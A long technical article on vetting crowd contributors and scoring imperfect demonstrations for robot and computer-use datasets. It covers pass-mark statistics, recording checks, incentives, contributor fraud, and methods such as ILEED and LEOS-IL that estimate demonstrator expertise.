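The mistakes in such a test have to be obvious, because even trained people often disagree about the root cause of a failure. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science looked for the step that had caused an AI agent's run to fail. When two of them examined the same run, they chose exactly the same step in 40.3% of cases, came within five steps of each other in 50.3%, and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. A developer therefore shouldn't fail a newcomer for missing a root cause. A dropped bowl is a fairer test item, with any answer within a second or two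 of the drop counted as correct.

### What twenty attempts can show

Suppose a newcomer opens the door in 16 of 20 attempts. Her measured success rate is 80%, but her true rate, the share she would achieve over thousands of attempts, could be quite different. A standard 95% interval, the Wilson interval, contains every true rate p that satisfies

|0.8 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/20)

If a contributor succeeds in 16 of 20 test attempts, the 95% confidence interval for her true success rate runs from about 58% to about 92%. She probably succeeds more than half the time, but the test can't distinguish someone who fails two times in five from someone who fails one time in ten.

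Because of this uncertainty, a test with a pass mark will sometimes pass or fail the wrong contributors. The table gives the probability that contributors with different true success rates will pass a test of 20 attempts.

| True success rate | Pass mark 14 | Pass mark 16 | Pass mark 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 61% | 24% | 4% |
| 80% | 91% | 63% | 21% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 96% | 68% |

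A pass mark of 16 out of 20 matches a minimum success rate of 80%, but it turns away 37% of people whose true rate is exactly 80% and admits 24% of those whose true rate is 70%. A mark of 18 keeps out nearly all the weaker people but also rejects a third of the excellent ones.

*Video2GUI* (2026) required its five raters, all graduate students who judged screen recordings, to score above 85% on 20 trial items, or at least 18 correct. A rater with a true accuracy of 80% would pass such a test about one time in five. With three tries, that rater's chance of passing rises to about half, so allowing retries can undo much of the benefit of a high pass mark.

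The mix of applicants also affects how many of those who pass are weak. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 900 have a true success rate of 60% and 100 have one of 90%. With a pass mark of 16, about 46 of the weak applicants and 96 of the strong ones pass. Nearly a third of those who pass are weak, although each weak applicant has only a 5% chance of passing.

Longer tests are more accurate but soon take too long. Measuring a success rate of about 80% to within five percentage points takes roughly 250 attempts. If one attempt and the reset after it take a minute, that is over four hours per person. For long computer tasks, even 20 attempts are impractical. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) uses annotators to judge each step of a software agent's work. It tests them on two sample tasks, and reviewers compare their judgments with reference answers. The reviewers see many decisions within each task, which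 makes the test more informative. If each task were scored only as a pass or a fail, two passes would leave an interval of 34% to 100% for the annotator's success rate.

The formula also assumes that a person's success rate stays the same throughout the test, which is rarely true of beginners. Someone who fails four of her first five attempts and then succeeds fifteen times in a row scores 16 out of 20, the same as someone who succeeds sixteen times and then fails four times, perhaps from fatigue. The first is the better person to hire. It makes sense to allow some practice before the test, set a fairly low entry mark, and keep recording results during paid work. The extra results also narrow the interval, to 71–87% after 80 successes in 100 attempts.

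### From one task to another

All these calculations measure success only on the task in the test. A contributor who opens microwave doors reliably may be poor at folding towels, where the cloth changes shape and both hands have to work together. The survey of task assignment similarly recommends that an entry test for labeling cover the different kinds of question in the job.

Before choosing a task in RoboCrowd, each volunteer did a tutorial of less than a minute, which involved touching both robot arms gently to the table. The researchers graded the tutorials and found a loose positive correlation between volunteers' lowest tutorial grades and the average quality of their later work. People whose later work was consistently good appeared more often in the group with smooth tutorials. Mirchandani and colleagues suggest using the tutorial as a first rough filter. The correlation is strong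 enough to help decide whom to watch more closely, but probably too loose to justify excluding anyone.

An easy test can also hide differences that matter later. In robomimic, operators' experience mattered far less on the drinks can task than on the Square task, so a test with cans alone would have made experience seem to matter little.

Skill can also come from experience that the test designer did not expect to matter. Two of the best performers among RoboCade's novices had played a lot of video games but had never controlled a robot, so a questionnaire about robot experience would not have distinguished them from the other novices.

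### Seventy thousand contributors

Testing contributors makes sense when they stay long enough afterward for the results to be useful. *AXIS* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where they rarely do. Volunteers steer a simulated robot arm in a web browser with a keyboard, mouse or gamepad. The dataset holds 50,129 demonstrations of 207 tasks, and the researchers thank over 70,000 community members for contributing, which averages less than one retained demonstration per person. RoboCrowd volunteers averaged about three and a half recordings each (817 from 231 people). A 20-attempt entry test would be longer than most people's entire contribution.

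AXIS therefore checks recordings instead of people. Each task comes with its own success checker, which runs in the browser and packages an attempt for upload once the task is complete. The platform's servers can then run the checker again, because the browser's verdict may be wrong. Other checks reject a recording for these reasons:

- **Structural:** fields are missing, the file is corrupt, or the number of states doesn't match the number of actions.
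- **Numerical:** a value is infinite, undefined or otherwise anomalous.
- **Physical:** the robot's state changes more from one moment to the next than a real arm could manage.

These checks catch broken files and failed tasks, but they don't show whether an operator succeeded through skill or luck. Skill is also harder to measure when volunteers upload only their successes. Unless the platform also logs failures, a volunteer who succeeds after nine failures looks the same as one who succeeds on the first try.

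After the checks, AXIS removes stretches where the arm barely moves and smooths the joint movements with a filter that fits short curves to neighbouring points. It then resamples the recording from 5 to 20 states a second. Zhao and colleagues measured how this processing affected jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and whether the robot still completed the task when it replayed the recording.

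| Version | Mean jerk | Replay success |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 11.59 | 100.0% |
| Smoothed | 2.92 | 91.4% |
| Smoothed and resampled | 2.22 | 86.2% |

Smoothing reduced mean jerk by 80.8%, but about one recording in seven no longer completed its task. It probably removed some quick, small corrections that the task needed, such as a nudge just before the fingers closed. Developers who smooth their data should run the success checker again afterwards. They should also judge contributors by the raw recordings, because smoothing hides shaky control but not missed grasps.

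Zhao and colleagues report that further training on AXIS raised an existing robot policy's success rate on a simulated benchmark from 83.9% to 88.8%. This shows that the data are useful, but not how much the checks contributed, because the comparison included no policy trained on the unchecked recordings.

### Sweets, puzzles and a leaderboard

Quality also depends on why people take part. Mirchandani and colleagues put their two-armed robot in a university café for two weeks and let anyone with a university card use it. They tested three motives: a reward, an interesting task, and comparison with other people.

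To test the effect of the reward, the researchers offered two nearly identical tasks, in which volunteers picked up either a Hi-Chew or a Tootsie Roll and kept it. In a separate survey of 16 people, 81% had preferred the Hi-Chew. Volunteers spent twice as much time on the Hi-Chew task. To test the effect of interest, the researchers offered the same sweet either from an open bin or from a sealed bag that the robot had to open and close again. Volunteers spent over four times as long on the bag task. Part of this gap must come from the bag task taking longer, since the researchers measured time rather than the number of attempts, but volunteers clearly didn't just choose the easiest way to get a sweet.

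Volunteers who looked at the leaderboard gave more demonstrations, and better ones on average, than those who didn't. Keen volunteers may have been more likely to look, so this doesn't prove that the leaderboard improved anyone's work. The leaderboard also ranked volunteers by points that depended on their own reports of success. That does little harm when the prize is a place on a café's screen, but paying contributors by the point would invite false reports.

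None of these incentives directly rewarded careful motion. The later RoboCade study suggests awarding points for high-quality demonstrations but leaves this to future work. Such a scheme would need a quality measure that contributors couldn't easily satisfy with poor demonstrations, since awarding points for speed, for instance, would make people hurry.

Free play took up 36.1% of the time in the café, and much of the rest was clumsy. The researchers still used the volunteers' task recordings, training policies first on a mix of these and expert demonstrations, then on the expert demonstrations alone. Compared with training only on expert data, this raised success from 20% to 40% on one sweet-picking task and from 60% to 80% on a new task, opening a bag of tools. With 40 trials per policy on the sweet-picking task, the 20-point gain there is near the limit of what chance could plausibly produce.

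Not every task benefited. On the jelly bean dispenser task, which no policy completed, the score for partial progress fell from 48.9 to 19.7 out of 100. Mirchandani and colleagues note that the volunteers' recordings of this task were especially varied.

### Reviewing written and on-screen work

Human review plays a larger part when the demonstration is a piece of writing or a session at a computer. An early example is InstructGPT, a language model that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022. They used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors. Applicants wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts, and the researchers graded each answer from 1 to 7 and looked for an average of about 6. The screening also included agreement tests on other parts of the job.

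Datasets of computer use are larger, and their makers mostly review the recordings. Wang and colleagues collected 22,625 demonstrations on desktop computers from crowdworkers and annotation companies. People checked every task and graded it as rejected, ok, good or excellent. The grades reflect how clear, varied and complex the task was, so an "excellent" recording may still contain clumsy steps, which Wang and colleagues allowed on purpose. A language model compares the screen before and after each action, and training skips the actions that the model marks as wrong or redundant. Training can then use the good parts of a flawed recording, provided the model can recognise mistakes.

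Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DigiData*, divided the work differently for 152,000 demonstrations on Android phones. A language model, tuned to accept few failures, first judged whether each demonstration had reached its goal, and people then reviewed the ones it rejected. The researchers removed the 5.3% that both the model and a person rejected. People therefore never saw the failures that the model wrongly accepted. The researchers report a success rate of 100% after this step, but only because they removed every demonstration that failed it. When their reviewers examined 20,000 recordings from an older dataset, Android in the Wild, only 84% had reached the goal.

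Thorough human review takes a lot of time. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark with 850 recordings by professional annotators, reports an average of 4.00 hours to design and record each task and 3.15 hours to review it. The recordings total 166 hours, so reviewers spent about 16 hours on each hour of footage. A benchmark needs more care than training data, but even a tenth of that effort would be impossible for the millions of hours of chore videos that companies now plan to buy.

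Review can improve future work as well as remove bad work, if contributors are told the result. Annotators for *CUA-Suite* (2026), a dataset from a team of about 70 people, received repeated feedback during a pilot phase. *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark of office tasks, sends rejected recordings to a different annotator to redo. This may fix the recording, but the first annotator loses the chance to practise what she got wrong.

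### Cheating for pay

The three obvious ways for a contributor to get paid without doing the work are to recognise the tests and do only those properly, to fabricate recordings, or to let a machine do the job. A contributor who commits this kind of fraud wants to satisfy the buyer with little effort, whereas one who deliberately poisons the data wants to change what the policy learns.

Workers recognize test items most easily when a company has few of them, because they see the same ones repeatedly, flag them and warn one another. They may also find clues that the company overlooked. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) invited back 26 workers who had behaved suspiciously in earlier video-rating jobs. Their answers suggested that some had been reading the file data instead of watching the video, so the researchers recommended test clips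 whose file data don't match the expected answer.

The weak test had distorted the study's results. Workers who passed the original test clips rated lightly compressed video −1.92, where zero means no visible difference. With no test, the score was −1.60. A new set of clips rejected 38.8% of submissions, and the score moved to −0.09, close to what theory predicts. The old test had made the results less accurate than using no test, probably because it favoured people who used the file data.

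Demonstrations have the advantage that a contributor who recognises a test must still perform the task, such as opening a door. She could rehearse a single motion if the objects always started in the same places, but a simulator can supply a new arrangement every time. AXIS already varies object positions automatically for its ordinary tasks. A new arrangement also exposes a reused recording, because the objects in the recording start in the wrong places.

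An obvious test can't measure how hard an annotator works on an ordinary day. Liu and colleagues analysed this as a game between a company that pays a bonus for passing and an annotator who weighs the bonus against the work. As the number of test questions grows, an annotator who works well above the pass mark becomes almost certain of the bonus, so she can ease off until she is only just above it. Luck therefore still affects who gets paid. In their model, even under the best contract, the variance of the outcome shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for n questions, whereas it would shrink exponentially if annotators' effort were fixed. Going from 20 questions to 80 divides the variance by about 2.4.

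A skilled friend may also take the entry test and then hand over the account. Hidden tests during ordinary work make this harder, as do identity checks like the café's card reader. A buyer of home videos could ask contributors to include an unpredictable detail, such as a particular cup on the left of the sink, and could also search for near-copies of earlier clips.

Machine-made work is harder to detect, because a success checker can't distinguish a person's work from a model's. A buyer who wanted human behaviour may pay for a language model's habits and mistakes. AgentHorizon bans its annotators from using AI, and they record their screens while they work. OSWorld-Pro also bans language models, and checks for repeated patterns and implausible working times. Wang and colleagues' recording tool captures mouse movements and key presses, which would let a buyer see whether a long answer was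 entered letter by letter or all at once.

None of these signs proves cheating, because someone who has done the same task fifty times will also repeat herself and work quickly. A patient cheat can also avoid suspicious timing by waiting before pasting. Suspicious timing is a reason to have a person look at the recording, or to ask the contributor to repeat the task live, before withholding her pay.

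## Can a contributor's skill be inferred from the data?

A developer who has already bought recordings can't test the people who made them. If she knows which contributor made each recording, she can still try to estimate their skill from the recordings, much as Dawid and Skene estimated doctors' error rates. But contributors rarely act in exactly the same state, so she can't count how often they agree. ILEED, the method that Beliaev and colleagues published in 2022, instead compares each contributor's actions with a single policy learned from everyone's recordings. The policy is a neural network, so it can predict an action even in a state that only one contributor reached, such as when the gripper is three centimetres left of the handle.

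### Expertise as a number between 0 and 1

ILEED gives each state s a short list of numbers, f(s), and each demonstrator i a list of the same length, ωᵢ. Each position in the lists stands for a skill, although nobody names the skills in advance. The state's number measures how much the skill matters there, and the demonstrator's number measures how good they are at it. Multiplying the lists position by position and adding the results gives their inner product, and the sigmoid function σ turns that into an expertise between 0 and 1:

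ρᵢ(s) = σ(f(s) · ωᵢ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Suppose the two skills are reaching and gripping, and a demonstrator's list is (2, −1). In open space, where only reaching matters, the state's list might be (2, 0), so the inner product is 4 and her expertise is 0.98. At the door handle, the state's list might be (0.5, 2), so the inner product is −1 and her expertise is 0.27.

If the robot chooses from a fixed set of actions A, the model mixes the best policy π* with random choice:

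πᵢ(a|s) = ρᵢ(s) π*(a|s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s))/|A|

With four actions, one of which is always best, a demonstrator with an expertise of 0.9 takes the best action 92.5% of the time. At 0.1 she takes it 32.5% of the time, not much more than the 25% expected by chance.

For continuous commands, such as distances, the best policy is a mixture of bell curves, and the model divides the variance of each curve by the demonstrator's expertise, ρ. At an expertise of 0.25, the variance is four times as large, so the typical error doubles. The centres of the curves don't change, so an unskilled demonstrator in this model aims at the right place but is less precise.

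### Fitting the policy and the expertise together

Neither π* nor anyone's expertise is known, so ILEED fits both by maximum likelihood. It adjusts the policy, the state lists and the demonstrator lists to minimise

L = −(1/N) Σ log πᵢ(aₙ | sₙ)

where i is the person who produced pair n. This is the behavioural cloning loss with each demonstrator's own noisy version of the policy in place of the policy itself. Setting every expertise to 1 turns it back into ordinary cloning.

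To see how expertise affects training, suppose there are four actions and the policy starts by giving each a probability of 0.25. The pull that one observed action exerts on the policy is the slope of its log-likelihood with respect to π(a|s), the policy's probability for that action:

ρ / (ρπ(a|s) + (1 − ρ)/4)

At π(a|s) = 0.25 this weight equals 4ρ, whereas cloning would give every action a weight of 4. An action by a demonstrator with ρ = 0.9 has a weight of 3.6, and one by a demonstrator with ρ = 0.1 has a weight of 0.4, so nine of the weaker demonstrator's actions balance one of the stronger's. The gap can widen during training. If the policy's probability for an action falls to 0.01, the stronger demonstrator's weight for that action is 26 and the weaker's is only 0.44.

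The slope with respect to expertise has the same denominator, and its numerator is π(a|s) − 1/4. A demonstrator's estimated expertise rises when she takes actions with above-chance probability under the policy and falls when she takes actions with below-chance probability. While the policy is uniform, this slope is zero and the expertise estimates don't change. If everyone starts with the same estimate, the policy first shifts towards the most common actions in the pooled recordings, and the estimates then rise for people who take those actions.

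### Two explanations for the same behaviour

Even unlimited data may not be enough to determine how skilled a demonstrator is. Suppose there are two actions, and a demonstrator takes the left one 70% of the time. The best policy might go left with probability 0.9, and her expertise might be 0.5, meaning she follows that policy half the time and otherwise picks at random. This predicts 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5/2 = 0.7. But the data would look the same if the best policy went left with probability 0.7 and she followed it perfectly. In fact, any best-policy probability from 0.7 to 1 fits the data for some level of expertise.

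Adding a second demonstrator shows which of the two is more skilled, but not how skilled either one is. If he goes left 60% of the time in the same state, he is half as far from random choice as the first demonstrator, so his expertise must be half of hers under every candidate for the best policy. The remaining ambiguity does no harm here if the robot always takes the most probable action, since every candidate policy favours going left. It matters if the robot samples its actions from the policy, because when left is correct, a policy that goes left with probability 0.7 errs more often than one that does so with probability 0.9.

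Beliaev and colleagues prove that the true best policy minimises their loss, but other policies may minimise it too. They prove that the best policy is the only minimiser under much stricter conditions. The demonstrators must behave as the model describes, the family of policies must contain the best one, and every demonstrator must have some chance of reaching every state. The true state lists must also be known, and each state's list must be a weighted sum of other states' lists, in a way that leaves only one set of expertise values consistent with the data.

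The last condition is there to stop the model from adjusting expertise separately in each state. In an example from the paper, three states have the lists (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), so the middle list is the sum of the others. One demonstrator acts perfectly in the first two states and has an expertise of about 0.14 in the third. The other has an expertise of about 0.14 in the first state and acts perfectly in the last two. In the first state, the correct probability of the best action is 0.8. The first demonstrator takes that action 80% of the time and the second takes it 40% of the time. Cloning learns the average, 60%, while ILEED recovers the correct 80%.

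In practice the state lists aren't known. ILEED has to learn them from the same recordings, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will find the best policy in a developer's data.

### Grid worlds, nuts and chess endgames

Beliaev and colleagues first simulated demonstrators in small grid worlds by replacing some of a trained program's actions with random ones. Each dataset came from ten demonstrators. The table gives average rewards, with a maximum of about 1, for a world with obstacles and one where the program has to fetch a key and unlock a door.

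| Expertise of the ten demonstrators | Obstacles, cloning | Obstacles, ILEED | Unlock, cloning | Unlock, ILEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.99, nine at 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Five at 0.99, five at 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| All at 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Evenly spread from 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

ILEED learned to avoid the obstacles from a dataset in which nine of the ten demonstrators acted almost at random. But it also beat cloning by a wide margin when all ten were nearly perfect, so some of its advantage must come from something other than sorting good demonstrators from bad. The test also favoured ILEED, because the researchers added exactly the kind of noise assumed in its model.

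ILEED's fit depends on its random starting point, so it was run 20 times on each dataset and the run with the highest likelihood was kept. In a separate test on the obstacle world, a single run beat the average demonstrator in 37% of trials, and the best of 20 runs did so in 84%. Demonstrators of similar skill were harder to rank. When their expertise ranged from 0.15 to 0.85, ILEED made some ranking errors and the policy's reward was 0.73. When it ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 with the same average, ILEED ranked them perfectly and the reward was 0.86.

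For human demonstrations, the researchers used robomimic's Square task, which has six operators of known experience. They added ILEED to recurrent cloning and compared it with the same policy trained without operators' identities. Trained on all 300 demonstrations, both succeeded 78.0% of the time. ILEED did better on every smaller dataset. Oddly, its largest gains came from datasets with only one skill group. It gained 7.4 points for the worse pair of operators, 8.0 for the okay pair and 6.7 for the better pair, but only 3 to 4 points when the researchers combined two groups.

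This is the opposite of what one would expect if the benefit came from giving weak operators less weight, since skill varies most in mixed groups. The two people in a pair may differ more than their shared label suggests, or an adjustable spread may help training for reasons unrelated to skill. Chance may also contribute, since each figure averages three training runs that sometimes differed by several points.

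Chess provided a more direct check, because players have ratings. Beliaev and colleagues took endgames with only kings and pawns from about 10 million online games and divided them into five groups by the players' ratings. ILEED was given the group each move came from but not how the groups ranked. From the weakest group to the strongest, its estimates of expertise were 0.9207, 0.9274, 0.9298, 0.9328 and 0.9329.

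The order is correct, although the top two groups are almost tied and all five estimates lie between 0.921 and 0.933. The researchers note that a small difference in accuracy can correspond to a large difference in rating. Still, a developer who saw only these numbers might conclude that everyone played about equally well. The researchers also ranked large groups, which they had formed using the ratings. Ranking individual contributors from 50 recordings each is much harder, and many platforms have even less data on each contributor.

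In the grid worlds, on the Square task and in chess, ILEED did no better when it let each person's expertise vary by state than when it used a single number per person. Varying expertise helped only in a fourth experiment, where three simulated demonstrators went through three small worlds in a row, each an expert in one and almost random in the other two. The best demonstrator earned an average reward of 0.44. When expertise could vary by state, ILEED combined the demonstrators' strengths and earned 0.70, compared with 0.19 when it used one number per person. People may well specialise like this across household chores, but a single robot task gives them less room to do so.

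*VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019) had earlier treated expertise as the amount of random noise that a demonstrator adds to the best action. The method also infers a reward function from the demonstrations and then trains a policy by trial and error, which reduces compounding error but requires a simulator. It ranked ten simulated demonstrators accurately, and its estimates of their noise were close except for the weakest.

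### Guessing who made each movement

People who lack a skill often make consistent mistakes. A beginner may, for example, grip a handle too low every time. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) allow for such mistakes with a method called LEOS-IL. It assumes that everyone's recordings mix the same good behaviour and the same bad behaviour in different proportions. Contributor i's expertise, αᵢ, is the share of her state-action pairs that come from the good behaviour.

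The method trains a classifier on a question with known answers: who produced this pair? Suppose Ana's pairs are good 90% of the time and Bo's 10%, and each supplied half the data. If a pair has probability x of being good, the probability that it is Ana's is

P(Ana) = 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x

A developer can solve this for x. If the classifier gives a 74% probability that a pair is Ana's, the pair has an 80% probability of being good. The method needs contributors who differ in how often they are good. If both were good half the time, P(Ana) would be 0.5 for every pair, and the classifier's output could not be used to estimate quality.

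The calculation requires the very proportions that the developer doesn't know, so LEOS-IL estimates them in a loop similar to Dawid and Skene's:

1. Guess each contributor's expertise at random, between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. Train the classifier to identify contributors, using the current guesses to convert its answers into a score for each pair.
3. Count the share of each contributor's pairs that score above 0.5, and take this as her new expertise.
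4. Repeat the training and counting. If everyone's estimates end up nearly equal, start again from new guesses.
5. Show an expert a few pairs with their labels. If most of the labels are wrong, swap good and bad throughout the dataset.

The expert is needed because, as with Dawid and Skene's method, the data would look the same if good and bad were swapped throughout. Pan and colleagues used only five expert queries for a dataset of 30,000 pairs, and a single query worked about as well in their tests with a simulated four-legged robot.

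The method then uses the scores as a reward to train a policy by trial and error in a simulator. It keeps updating the scores during training, treating the policy's early attempts as examples of poor behaviour.

### Programs in place of people

Pan and colleagues used artificial demonstrators in these tests instead of people. They trained a program to control a simulated body, saved an early, clumsy version and a final, capable one, and mixed state-action pairs from the two to create six demonstrators with 5,000 pairs each. The demonstrators' expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in one test and from 0.05 to 0.15 in the other.

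In the wide range, LEOS-IL estimated expertise with an average error below 0.004 and labelled at least 99.9% of pairs correctly. In the low range, its estimates were too high. For the four-legged robot, it estimated true values of 0.05, 0.07, 0.09, 0.11, 0.13 and 0.15 as 0.148, 0.170, 0.187, 0.207, 0.222 and 0.246. It ranked the demonstrators correctly, but its estimate for the weakest was almost three times the true value.

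The method also mislabelled many pairs. For a simulated walker, it initially marked about 7,000 pairs as good, but only about 3,000 of them were. Its overall accuracy was still 86%, because nine in ten pairs were bad and it labelled most of those correctly. After the updates during policy training, for each body tested, at least 88% of the pairs marked as good were good.

The table shows the trained policies' simulator scores. For comparison, the last column gives the scores of GAIL, an older imitation method that also trains in a simulator, when given only the good pairs.

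| Simulated body | Expertise range | ILEED | LEOS-IL | GAIL, good pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.1–0.9 | 1,428 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| Ant | 0.05–0.15 | 1,377 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1–0.9 | 1,526 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.05–0.15 | 3,768 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 0.1–0.9 | 17 | 305 | 294 |
| Swimmer | 0.05–0.15 | 34 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker2d | 0.1–0.9 | 440 | 3,959 | 3,703 |
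| Walker2d | 0.05–0.15 | 605 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

LEOS-IL comes close to the method given information on which pairs were good, and in the wide range it often does slightly better. Its lead over ILEED is harder to interpret because ILEED trained only on the recordings, while LEOS-IL could train in the simulator. The scores are also averages over the last five saved policies, and ILEED's policies sometimes got much worse late in training. ILEED's best policy for the swimmer in the wide range scored 345, more than LEOS-IL's average of 305. But on the ant, even ILEED's best policy scored only 2,189.

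Pan and colleagues also gave LEOS-IL the true share of good pairs, which a developer wouldn't know. The method keeps that fixed share of the pairs as its examples of good behaviour during policy training. In the low-range ant test, where 10% of pairs were good, keeping 20% cut the score from 5,932 to 1,757, while keeping 5% barely affected it. A developer estimating the share should therefore guess low.

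### Mistakes that most contributors make

Statistical methods can score a common habit as skill. Suppose six contributors open an oven that has a release button. At the latch, they can pull the door, press the button, wait or back away. Five contributors usually pull, which opens the door but strains the latch, and the sixth usually presses the button. Each contributor takes her usual action 85% of the time and the other three actions 5% of the time each.

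If ILEED's policy always pulls, an expertise of 0.8 fits the five exactly, since 0.8 + 0.2/4 = 0.85. The sixth gets an expertise of zero, because random choice is the model's closest fit to someone who keeps pressing the button. The average log-likelihood per action is −0.72. If the policy always presses the button instead, the sixth gets 0.8, the others get zero, and the average falls to −1.25. Maximum likelihood therefore favours the policy that pulls, which gives the only careful contributor zero expertise. The fitted ILEED policy never presses the button, whereas plain cloning on the same recordings would still press it 18% of the time.

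The outcome can change if the contributors' behaviour in other states shows who is skilled. Suppose the five are so erratic there that their expertise is 0.1, while the sixth has 0.9. With a uniform starting policy, one press of the button has a weight of 3.6, and the five pulls have a combined weight of 2.0. This is how a single good demonstrator could outweigh nine poor ones in the grid worlds, where the poor ones acted at random and so didn't agree on any wrong action. A bad habit shared by competent people would be much harder to correct.

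In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) extended ILEED to handle consistent mistakes. Their method, IRLEED, assumes that each demonstrator i pursues a distorted reward r + εᵢ, where r is the true reward and εᵢ is her personal bias. A separate number measures how precisely she acts on that distorted reward.

One comparison of ILEED and IRLEED used a simulated moon landing with three programs as demonstrators. When the demonstrators were imprecise but unbiased, ILEED scored 1.06 times as much as the best demonstrator and IRLEED scored 1.18 times as much. When they were precise but biased, the ratios were 0.85 for ILEED and 1.14 for IRLEED.

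Personal biases can be separated from the reward only if they differ between people. Suppose everyone undervalues the latch by the same amount, c. Each person's behaviour depends on the sum of the reward r and their personal bias εᵢ, so a reward of r − c with no biases fits the behaviour exactly as well as a reward of r with a bias of −c for everyone. IRLEED also penalises large personal biases to prevent overfitting, which favours moving the shared part into the reward. In Beliaev and Pedarsani's grid-world experiments, each demonstrator's bias was drawn independently from a distribution centred on zero, so the biases tended to cancel out. They note that IRLEED is not guaranteed to recover the true reward.

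LEOS-IL can cope with a very common bad behaviour. In the low-range test, all six demonstrators showed the same clumsy behaviour at least 85% of the time. The method could still separate it from the good behaviour because the demonstrators differed slightly in how often they showed each one, and an expert then identified which was good. But if everyone strains the latch equally often, the pairs that show it can't be used to infer who produced them. If the most skilled contributors strain it most often, because they work fastest, the method will score it as good behaviour. The expert's answers can't correct this unless one of the few pairs shown includes the latch, and even then the method can only swap the labels of the entire dataset or leave them as they are.

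### When a name stands for a kitchen

A classifier can identify contributors by cues other than skill. If Ana and Bo each film in their own kitchens, it can tell their recordings apart by the tiles. In the earlier example, P(Ana) should lie between 0.1 and 0.9, because each of them produces some pairs of both kinds. With the tiles visible, it would be close to 1 for all of Ana's pairs and close to 0 for all of Bo's. The best fit would then label all of Ana's pairs as good and all of Bo's as bad.

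The next step of the loop would set Ana's expertise to 1 and Bo's to 0, which the classifier's answers would fit perfectly. The rule that restarts the method when estimates are nearly equal wouldn't help, since these estimates are as far apart as possible. An expert who checks a few random pairs might not notice the problem either, because the labels will usually look right if most of Ana's pairs are good and most of Bo's are bad. But the developer would lose every good pair that Bo made. The tests by Pan and colleagues couldn't reveal this problem, because their demonstrators differed only in how they mixed the same two programs.

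An experiment with Atari games shows how a recording's format can be confused with skill. Beliaev and Pedarsani combined recordings of a trained program with recordings of adept human players. The human recordings came from screenshots of a web browser, with different colours and a different sampling rate, and policies trained on them alone did very badly. Adding the human recordings to the program's still raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 in Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 in Qbert. ILEED's score rose slightly in Space Invaders and fell in Qbert. Separating the sources was useful, but a low estimate of the human players' expertise would have reflected the format of their recordings rather than how well they played.

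Estimates of skill can also be confused by which tasks each person records. If Ana films only oven tasks and Bo films only towel folding, the policy learns to fold towels entirely from Bo. His estimated expertise then depends mostly on how predictable he is, so he could get a high estimate by folding every towel badly in the same way. Towel folding may also be harder than the oven tasks, which would make a good contributor look erratic. Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that their method has difficulty when demonstrators leave parts of the task unexplored.

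Differences in style cause errors even when everyone does the same task. In the obstacle example, Ana always passes on the left, and Bo and Cleo always pass on the right. With two actions, ILEED fits best when the policy always goes right and Ana's expertise is zero, which gives an average log-likelihood of −0.23. A policy that goes left a third of the time, with full expertise for everyone, gives −0.64. ILEED therefore makes the same mistake about Ana as a majority vote.

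When planning the collection, a developer can reduce these problems by having every contributor do a few of the same tasks from the same starting positions, and by rotating the other tasks so that no one records only one kind. The shared tasks also give her success rates to compare with the inferred ranking. For existing recordings, she can train a classifier to identify the contributor from the first frame alone, before anyone has moved. If it succeeds, contributors' names correlate with rooms or cameras, and she should crop or mask the background before estimating anyone's skill.

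## What does the recording itself reveal about quality?

Many datasets don't record who made each demonstration, and when they do, a contributor's name may correlate with the kitchen they recorded in rather than their skill. A developer can instead score each recording from its states and actions alone, but this requires a definition of quality. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) offers an influential one, which calls a dataset good if a policy trained on it visits the same states as the demonstrator. By this definition, a recording's quality isn't fixed, because it also depends on the training method and the rest of the data.

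### Consistent actions, covered states

Let ρ be the share of time the trained policy spends in each state and ρ* the same for the demonstrator. Let π and π* be their policies. Belkhale and colleagues prove that over T steps

D(ρ, ρ*) ≤ (1/T) Σₜ (T − t) E[D(π(·|s), π*(·|s))]

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. E is the average over the states that the trained policy reaches at step t, counting from zero. The right-hand side depends on action divergence, which is how much the two policies' actions differ in those states. In a demonstration with 160 steps, a difference at the first step has 160 times the weight of one at the last.

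To keep action divergence low, the demonstrator should act predictably in each state. Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures how unpredictable the demonstrator is in a state, where p is the probability of each action. It is 0 bits if the demonstrator always takes the same action and 1 bit if they choose between two actions with equal probability. A dataset has high action consistency if this entropy is low when averaged over the states the demonstrator visits.

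The data should also cover the states the policy will reach. Belkhale and colleagues define coverage as the probability that the policy's next state lies within a small distance ε of at least one of N next states sampled from the demonstrator.

A dataset can gain coverage while losing consistency. If a demonstrator's hand shakes, the gripper visits many unusual positions, but the training data also includes the shaky commands that took it there. Belkhale and colleagues tested this with a program that performed robomimic's Square task. In some datasets, they added random noise to the robot's motion after each command, so the recordings showed unusual states with a correct response to each. In others, they added noise to the commands themselves, which produced about the same spread of states.

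With 50 demonstrations, a policy trained on noisy motion succeeded 69.7% of the time and one trained on noisy commands 49.3%. With 200 demonstrations, the gap narrowed to 82.0% versus 73.0%, because random errors in the commands partly cancel when there are more examples. At the highest level of motion noise, success with 50 demonstrations fell to 39.7%, probably because the states were spread too thinly.

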